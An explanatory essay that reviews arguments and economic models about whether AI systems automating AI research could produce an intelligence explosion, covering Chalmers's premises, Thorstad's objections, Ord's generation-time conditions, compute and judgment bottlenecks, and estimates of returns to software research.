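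Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only scale until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithm had stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case in which efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. It is therefore risky to attribute a faster fall in loss to new ideas, even when the acceleration is as large as the sevenfold one since early 2026 that Cotra and Denain (2026) found in OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

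The transformer's advantage grew gradually after 2017 because compute budgets grew gradually. Whoever finds the next such idea could have far more compute from the start, and might get most of the benefit in one training run. But the idea could look useless or even harmful in a small test, so researchers would need expensive experiments to recognize it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

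Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same work. Apart from the transformer and the corrected scaling law, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He infers that once researchers have an approach, they quickly get close to the best it can do. If the same were true of the next approach, there would be no long period of slow refinement, and the jump would be sharp. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. The argument also depends on the next approach working well at small scale, where the transformer's advantage was smallest.

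Research on data gives Hanson's view more support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found in small-scale tests that improvements in public training data from 2019 to 2025 mattered more than improvements in model design since GPT-2. They warn against concluding from this that work on models was much less important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with a recent program called nanochat. Byrnes roughly estimates that this 600-fold drop came from cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), better use of the chips (2.5 times) and better data (8 times).

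Better methods can still greatly reduce the compute needed for training. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a small AI developer, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. A company using the same recipe with $100 million could immediately train with 200 times as much compute as Magic did. This is a smaller version of the overhang Byrnes describes. A fiftyfold reduction is equivalent to less than three years of growth in compute, and the largest companies may already have similar methods.

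### Whether AI must understand itself

If people can build AI without understanding intelligence, perhaps AI can improve AI without understanding it either. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that full self-improvement does require a form of self-knowledge. The paper starts from a problem the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann thought that below a critical level of complexity each machine builds a simpler one, and that above it the process can become "explosive".

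His design for a machine above that level has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a tape that describes the other three parts. The controller runs the copier to duplicate the tape, runs the constructor to build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process. If a random change to the tape adds something useful, later generations inherit it.

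Zhang and colleagues replace construction with simulation. Their self-improving program runs a simulation of its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits the code accordingly:

new program = M(V(f(program)))

Here f is the simulation, V the evaluation and M the modification. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that programs can have this kind of access to their own code. The paper conjectures that, within its formal model, only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without outside help. Even if this is true, such a system might not succeed. The paper also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly judge every possible modification.

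According to Zhang and colleagues, current language models have at most "quasi-introspection". Models can monitor some of their own behavior, but nobody has shown that they can access and modify a complete enough description of themselves. Existing self-improvement loops also tend to stall. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites the code around its language model, still depends on outside benchmarks to tell whether a change helped. These failures could come from a lack of introspection, but unreliable feedback would explain them just as well.

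However, an AI company can improve its AI without a model that edits itself. Its AI agents can change the training code or data, train a new network from random parameters and test whether it is better than the last one. The agents can read the code, and they don't need a description of the trillion parameters in their own network. Human researchers have improved AI this way for years without understanding their models' parameters or their own brains. Von Neumann's design also works without understanding, since the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it and the useful changes are random.

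The conjecture also depends on what counts as the system. A language model alone would need access to a description of its own parameters. If the system is the whole research operation, including its code, data and tests, the company's files already contain a usable description, so the threshold is much less of an obstacle.

Self-knowledge could still make improvement faster. Researchers usually have to train a network to find out whether a change to its design helps. An AI system that could reliably predict the result would let them skip many long training runs.

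## How AI that improves AI could produce explosive growth

Even if AI systems can improve their successors without understanding themselves, progress won't necessarily speed up. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) divided Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into separate premises, which makes it easier to see where the argument could fail.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

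1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if the explosion took a lifetime. He also makes an exception for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build a successor.

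Chalmers argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it much faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but notes that some critics doubt whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, or whether machines can have it. Chalmers answers that the argument does not depend on general intelligence. It requires only some ability for which any gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have more of it. Programming might be such an ability. Relying on a specific ability narrows the conclusion, however, since an explosion in programming ability might not bring the ability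 to solve scientific or social problems.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't get geniuses just by becoming better at reproduction. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops increasing intelligence at some point. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

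Thorstad objects that such extensions may bring only small gains. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in compute had produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling underground oil reservoirs. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. For chess and Go, the improvement looks linear only because it is measured in Elo ratings rather than odds of winning. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts. But AI+ requires only a modest gain over human ability, and developers can seek it through better methods as well as more compute.

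Most of the dispute is about the step from AI+ to AI++. Here Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

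Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but thinks a 10% gain would more likely lead to a next gain of well over 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who in his view was only somewhat better at designing things than the average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example is weak evidence about a long series of improvements, because Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to the example, but they don't refute the proportionality thesis.

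Thorstad's own objection to the thesis is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not from who works on them. Thorstad also expects physical limits and bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

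The main reply to the objection about diminishing returns is that they reduce what a fixed amount of research achieves, but an AI feedback loop can increase the amount of research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat these as opposing forces and ask which is stronger. They also suggest that better algorithms could help get around some bottlenecks, since algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

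Thorstad's most general objection is that sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so it would take extraordinary evidence to make it credible. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, responds partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis, which needs less evidence, from a strong one. It argues that the objections are much less compelling against the weak version. For the strong version, it relies on evidence about growth in machine learning and on a mathematical model.

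### What the exponent does

Most such models build on the equation from earlier:

rate of improvement = constant × (level)^p

Suppose that the level starts at 1 and the constant is 0.5 a year. The three columns differ only in p.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
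| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The difference arises because each doubling in this equation takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 0.5, that is about 1.4 times as long, so growth continues forever but its percentage rate keeps falling. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

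For any p above 1, a system that starts at level 1 reaches infinity after 1 / ((p − 1) × constant) years. Small changes in p can move that date a lot. With the constant fixed at 0.5, it takes 4 years if p is 1.5, 20 years if p is 1.1, and 200 years if p is 1.01.

### The software loop

Where would p come from? Economists often start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, it is:

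rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort and coordination problems. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time get only about 1.5 times as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A reduces that percentage by about a quarter.

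With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, percentage growth slows down. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing human population, which supplied more researchers. But better technology doesn't directly create more human researchers, while better AI software can create more AI researchers. If A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the compute available for running AI researchers, then

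L = C × A

Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research work. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Whether later doublings are faster or slower then depends on β.

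| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.4, so p = 1.2 | β = 0.8, so p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In both cases, a doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which then does about 1.5 times as much useful work. If β is 0.4, the next doubling needs 1.3 times as much useful work as the last one, so it takes less time. If β is 0.8, it needs 1.7 times as much, so it takes longer. In the accelerating case, all the remaining doublings, however many, would happen within two years of the tenth.

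The same threshold appears in the *returns to software research*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate these returns from historical data. In Jones's model, efficiency keeps growing at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so research effort must double β/λ times for each doubling of efficiency. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so each doubling of cumulative effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency.

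If the returns, λ/β, are greater than 1, then λ is greater than β, so p is also greater than 1. The returns are 1.5 in the accelerating example and 0.75 in the slowing one. But the same returns can go with different values of p. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, the returns would still be 1.5, but p would be only 1.1, and the acceleration would be gentler. Eth and Davidson conclude from their data that the returns are probably above 1.

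This also clarifies what follows from Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, so companies needed about 18 times as much effort to keep up the pace. That is just over four doublings of effort, but capacity doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell sharply even though each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of capacity. Falling productivity alone therefore can't show that a feedback loop would slow down. (The example concerns hardware, and software may have much lower returns.)

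### Copies, speed-ups and intelligence

The equation L = C × A assumes that running twice as many copies of an AI researcher doubles the research labor. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, one of its authors defended this assumption by imagining a machine that duplicates a talented researcher called Ava. The author argued that copies of Ava could retrain and come up with their own ideas, while a company hiring more people would eventually have to settle for less talented ones. A commenter agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people.

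Which view is right could determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. If doubling the number of copies raised effective labor by only about 41%, effective labor would grow with the square root of the number of copies. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p would then fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the loop would slow down. Developers might avoid some of this problem by training different models, but that would use compute that could otherwise run more copies.

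A loop below the threshold could still bring very rapid progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates the initial speed-up when AI takes over research from the acceleration or slowdown that follows. If automation initially made research ten times as fast, the ten doublings in the slowing example would take two years instead of 20. Efficiency would rise about a thousandfold, even though each doubling took longer than the last. This could count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but not under Cunningham and colleagues' stricter one.

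Ord points out that a model of this type describes an explosion in labor rather than in intelligence, because A only measures how efficiently a company can run AI researchers of a given ability. This makes the model conservative in one respect, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that is good at everything. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

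### Several loops at once

The software model keeps compute fixed, but better AI could also help people design chips, build factories and earn money to buy more chips and factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, so an explosion doesn't require every sector to pass the threshold by itself.

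A simplified calculation shows how this works. In the slowing software example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so p is 0.8. Now suppose that each doubling of software efficiency also leads to c doublings of compute. The growth exponent becomes

p = 1 + λ − β + cλ

Two feedback loops that couldn't sustain acceleration separately would do so together if c is greater than one-third, meaning that each doubling of software efficiency increases compute by more than about 26%.

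In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. That condition matters because chip factories and power stations depend on physical work as well as research.

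### Why the time around the loop matters

Ord argues that growth equations of this type make singular growth look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous, so even the tiniest gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can help them. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

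A microphone near a loudspeaker has the same kind of delay. If they are 30 meters apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a continuous curve to describe them well. AI generations can last months or years, which makes the difference between the steps and the curve much larger.

If the gain in each generation equals the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If a generation takes six months, the system reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years. In the corresponding continuous equation, with p equal to 2, the level reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step system has only reached 2.

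Larger gains per generation wouldn't change this. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can be much faster than exponential, as it is here, but it can't reach a singularity, where the total becomes infinite in finite time. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

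Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, and the generation time must shrink toward zero quickly enough for that. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by researchers, and that AI takes over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on:

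2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. This happens only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length would eventually exceed any number of years. Ord calls the requirement that the total stay finite the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher Zeno's puzzles about performing infinitely many steps.

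Capability must also grow without limit over those infinitely many generations, which Ord calls the *boundlessness condition*. This is easy to meet. Adding one point per generation is enough, and so is adding 1 point, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, since that sum has no limit. Ord's theorem is that growth in such a system is singular if and only if it meets both conditions, so even enormous gains in capability can't produce a singularity if the generations shorten too slowly.

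One of Ord's comparisons shows how little singular growth has to do with speed in the ordinary sense. In one loop, the n-th generation takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it has more than 600 digits, yet this growth isn't singular. In another loop, the n-th generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. That loop does produce a singularity, but it takes about 100 years to reach infinity and gains only about 69 points in the first 50. Decades of unremarkable progress could therefore precede even a true singularity.

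A shrinking doubling time isn't a reliable sign of singular growth either. In the squaring example, the average time per doubling falls from six months in the first generation to about 17 days in the fifth, although every generation still takes six months.

### The phases of an explosion

Each generation of AI could take less time to develop than the last if AI makes its own training faster, a possibility Eth and Davidson considered. If a three-month training run became 10% shorter each time, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months, but the hundredth would have to finish in under four minutes. Eth and Davidson don't expect such improvements to continue forever, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

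Some loops take much longer than others. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI can rewrite some of the software around its model in seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

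A minimum generation time removes the singularity from Solomonoff's example but still allows very fast growth. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the minimum, speed is 64 times its starting value. A year later it is about 260,000 times that starting value.

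Ord considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would follow a similar path. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be well below the physical limits of intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their own limits first, or the available data might lack the information needed to learn some skills.

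Some continuous equations also produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), growth is doubly exponential. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil preferred this equation because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is a narrow exception among continuous equations, but if there is a minimum generation time, it occurs whenever gains per generation grow faster than the level itself.

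### What measurements can show

Researchers might hope to measure p and find out whether an explosion has begun. In the continuous model, however, the time needed to reach infinity is

total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from the current level to infinity

where f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A. The total depends on every level that the system has yet to reach, so measurements at the levels it has already passed can't determine it.

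The system with p at 1.5 in the first table reaches 16 by year 3. Perfect measurements up to then would fit singular growth that reaches infinity a year later. But if p then fell to 0.5 because researchers had run out of easy improvements, the level would be only 64 in year 4 and about 1,000 in year 10. World population is a real example. As Thorstad notes, a well-known 1960 model of its accelerating growth implied an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

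This is a more precise version of Thorstad's complaint about Turing, that high returns at one point don't establish high returns later. A system with p below 1 so far could also accelerate later, for instance once AI can do a part of research that had held everything else back. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a measured p below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how p changes and how far generation times can fall. Even this may not help much when p is close to 1, because tiny differences in p change the long-run outcome and measurements of AI capability are rough.

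### Whether explosive growth would be a jump

None of the continuous equations produces a discontinuity before the singularity. Raising p from just below the threshold of 1 to just above it makes little difference at first. With the constant at 0.5 a year, a system with p at 0.99 reaches a level of about 131 after ten years, and one with p at 1.01 reaches about 169. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time, but its growth has no identifiable moment of takeoff.

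AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that outsized gains from more hardware would cause a discontinuity only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, because otherwise developers would already have been using it. The same reasoning applies to AI research. In the gradual takeoff that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes, even early systems speed up the work a little, so the acceleration starts long before AI can replace researchers completely.

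Most of the speed-up could still come near the end of automation. Suppose that AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, and that the remaining steps take as long as before. If AI does half of the work, research as a whole is twice as fast. At 90% it is nine times as fast, at 99% it is 50 times as fast, and at 100% it is 100 times as fast. A company that automated another tenth of the work every year would take nine years to reach a ninefold speed-up and one more to reach a hundredfold one. AI's rate of improvement would then rise abruptly, although its capability wouldn't jump.

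Gaps between releases can also make smooth progress look like a jump. If a company releases a model every six months, each new model normally contains six months of progress. If AI made the company's research 20 times as fast, the next release would contain ten years of progress at the old rate, enough to reach AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Customers would see a sudden leap between the two releases, while the company's researchers could have seen capability rise steadily through the versions in between.

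## What could weaken the feedback, and how strong it is estimated to be

In the simplest feedback equation, AI researchers need only chips to run on. In practice, AI research also takes experiments, training data, human decisions and the time to train each new model. If AI makes thinking abundant while one of these stays scarce, the scarce input becomes a *bottleneck*, and each added AI researcher contributes less than the last.

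### Compute for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest into experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas.

How much this would slow them down depends on whether labor can replace compute. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. More labor could replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design each test carefully and run only the most promising ones. But if a method's benefits appear only in very large models, researchers have to train one to test it.

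Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. The table shows total research effort when labor grows but compute for experiments stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

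When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. At 0.5, for example, unlimited labor can at most double it. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, though at exactly 1 the gains are much smaller than the increase in labor.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for leading AI companies. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a small price change by buying much more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. They estimated σ at about 2.6, which would let the loop accelerate without more compute.

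The second calculation replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, since those experiments take more compute as models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ was about zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more compute.

The two results disagree because nobody knows how large an experiment must be for researchers to trust it. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a fixed multiple of training compute. This assumption almost guarantees that the number of large experiments stays constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. They found the second calculation somewhat more believable, but it changed their minds only a little. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

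Even if labor and compute are complements, better algorithms could relieve the shortage of compute. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so both inputs grow. The company loses this benefit if it uses the saved compute to build a more capable model and then needs larger experiments to improve it.

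### Data, judgment and training time

A model can't learn a skill if its training data contain nothing to learn it from, however good the algorithm is. Cunningham and colleagues note that filtering pretraining text more carefully seems to bring a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning may be easier to produce in large numbers, since AI systems could help design them, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

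Human judgment could be a longer-lasting limit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting in September 2026 on Anthropic's figures for automated research, argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects people to give AI whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. In Anthropic's chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still 0%. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes essentially all of the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited.

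Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this limit into the feedback equation. The standard version treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. It therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labor, research effort can then be at most

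(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 times when tasks are perfect complements, and about 370 times at Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61.

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates from METR's data on time horizons that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person. If Narayanan is right that some of the remaining work consists of short decisions that are hard for other reasons, a longer time horizon would be little help in predicting when AI could make them.

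Training time slows the loop by lengthening each generation. Suppose a run takes three months and efficiency then quadruples. The company can train for another three months with the equivalent of four times the compute, or finish in six weeks with the equivalent of twice the compute. Faster generations therefore mean smaller gains per generation. Forethought's broad conclusions didn't change when it modeled companies using some of their software progress to shorten training runs.

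### Estimates of the returns to software research

With compute fixed and research fully automated, progress accelerates if the returns to software research are above 1. Eth and Davidson report an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition figure is based on the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one, which may fall at a different rate.

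Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published further estimates in 2025, which Tadepalli compares with the others. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). They measured research effort by the number of published papers. This measure leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the important parts of their design that language models have borrowed from computer vision.

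These estimates come from years when researchers' compute also grew each year. To estimate the returns without that growth, Ho and Whitfill assumed a σ of 1 and estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Under those assumptions, doubling labor alone raises research effort by only 26%, and the returns fall to a third of the original estimates, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Both of the lower figures are well below the threshold.

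The size of this correction is very uncertain. Spending shows how much compute matters only if companies divide their budgets well, and they may also buy chips for future use. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight for compute of about 0.2 instead of two-thirds, which would reduce the language model estimate only to about 1.5. But the researchers were imagining a tenfold cut, and full automation could reduce the compute per researcher by far more.

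Forethought's own estimate, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the image recognition figure and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Returns after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods such as fine-tuning and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
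| Researchers get no larger computers for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is slightly above 1, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the steps involve a good deal of guesswork, and one of them could reverse the conclusion. At that step, Forethought cuts the returns by only a quarter to account for the lack of new compute, partly because rising compute hasn't let companies run more experiments at the size of their largest models, which have grown too. If Forethought had instead divided the returns by three, as Ho and Whitfill did, and kept the other proportions the same, the final figure would be about 0.5.

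Davidson and Houlden used these returns to estimate how much progress would follow once AI could do all AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. They gave about a 40% chance of three years of progress in four months. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, to which they assume software and compute contributed equally, so three years of progress from software alone would take six years of software progress at its recent pace.

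The 60% figure doesn't depend mainly on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six, so at the median the loop only has to avoid slowing down much. Ten years of progress requires an average speed-up of 20, which usually takes returns well above 1 and a lot of room for software to improve. They guess that software could improve by a factor of a million to ten million billion before reaching its limits. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

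Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of returns that both have to be above 1. The *capability returns* measure how quickly AI takes over tasks from people, and the *efficiency returns* measure how quickly the AI research done by a given number of chips grows. Capability isn't enough by itself, because automating more tasks with the same chips spreads them more thinly. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, comfortably above the threshold. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86 (both in logarithmic units), so the efficiency returns are

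0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, and counting them would lower the share.

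### What one point of capability has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other end, by asking how useful each improvement in AI has to be for the loop to sustain itself. Their condition is that the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

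The first term, the returns to software research, is set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmark results on a single scale. With capability defined as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is estimated at about 6.5. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

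Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, and its next model gains about 4.5 ECI points as a result. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, productivity nearly doubles, which is roughly what the company needs to double efficiency again in the same time. If each point raises it by 9%, productivity rises by less than half, and the next doubling takes longer.

The 9% figure is based on data from Anthropic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. The survey also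 concerns engineering work, while research depends on compute and other inputs as well. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

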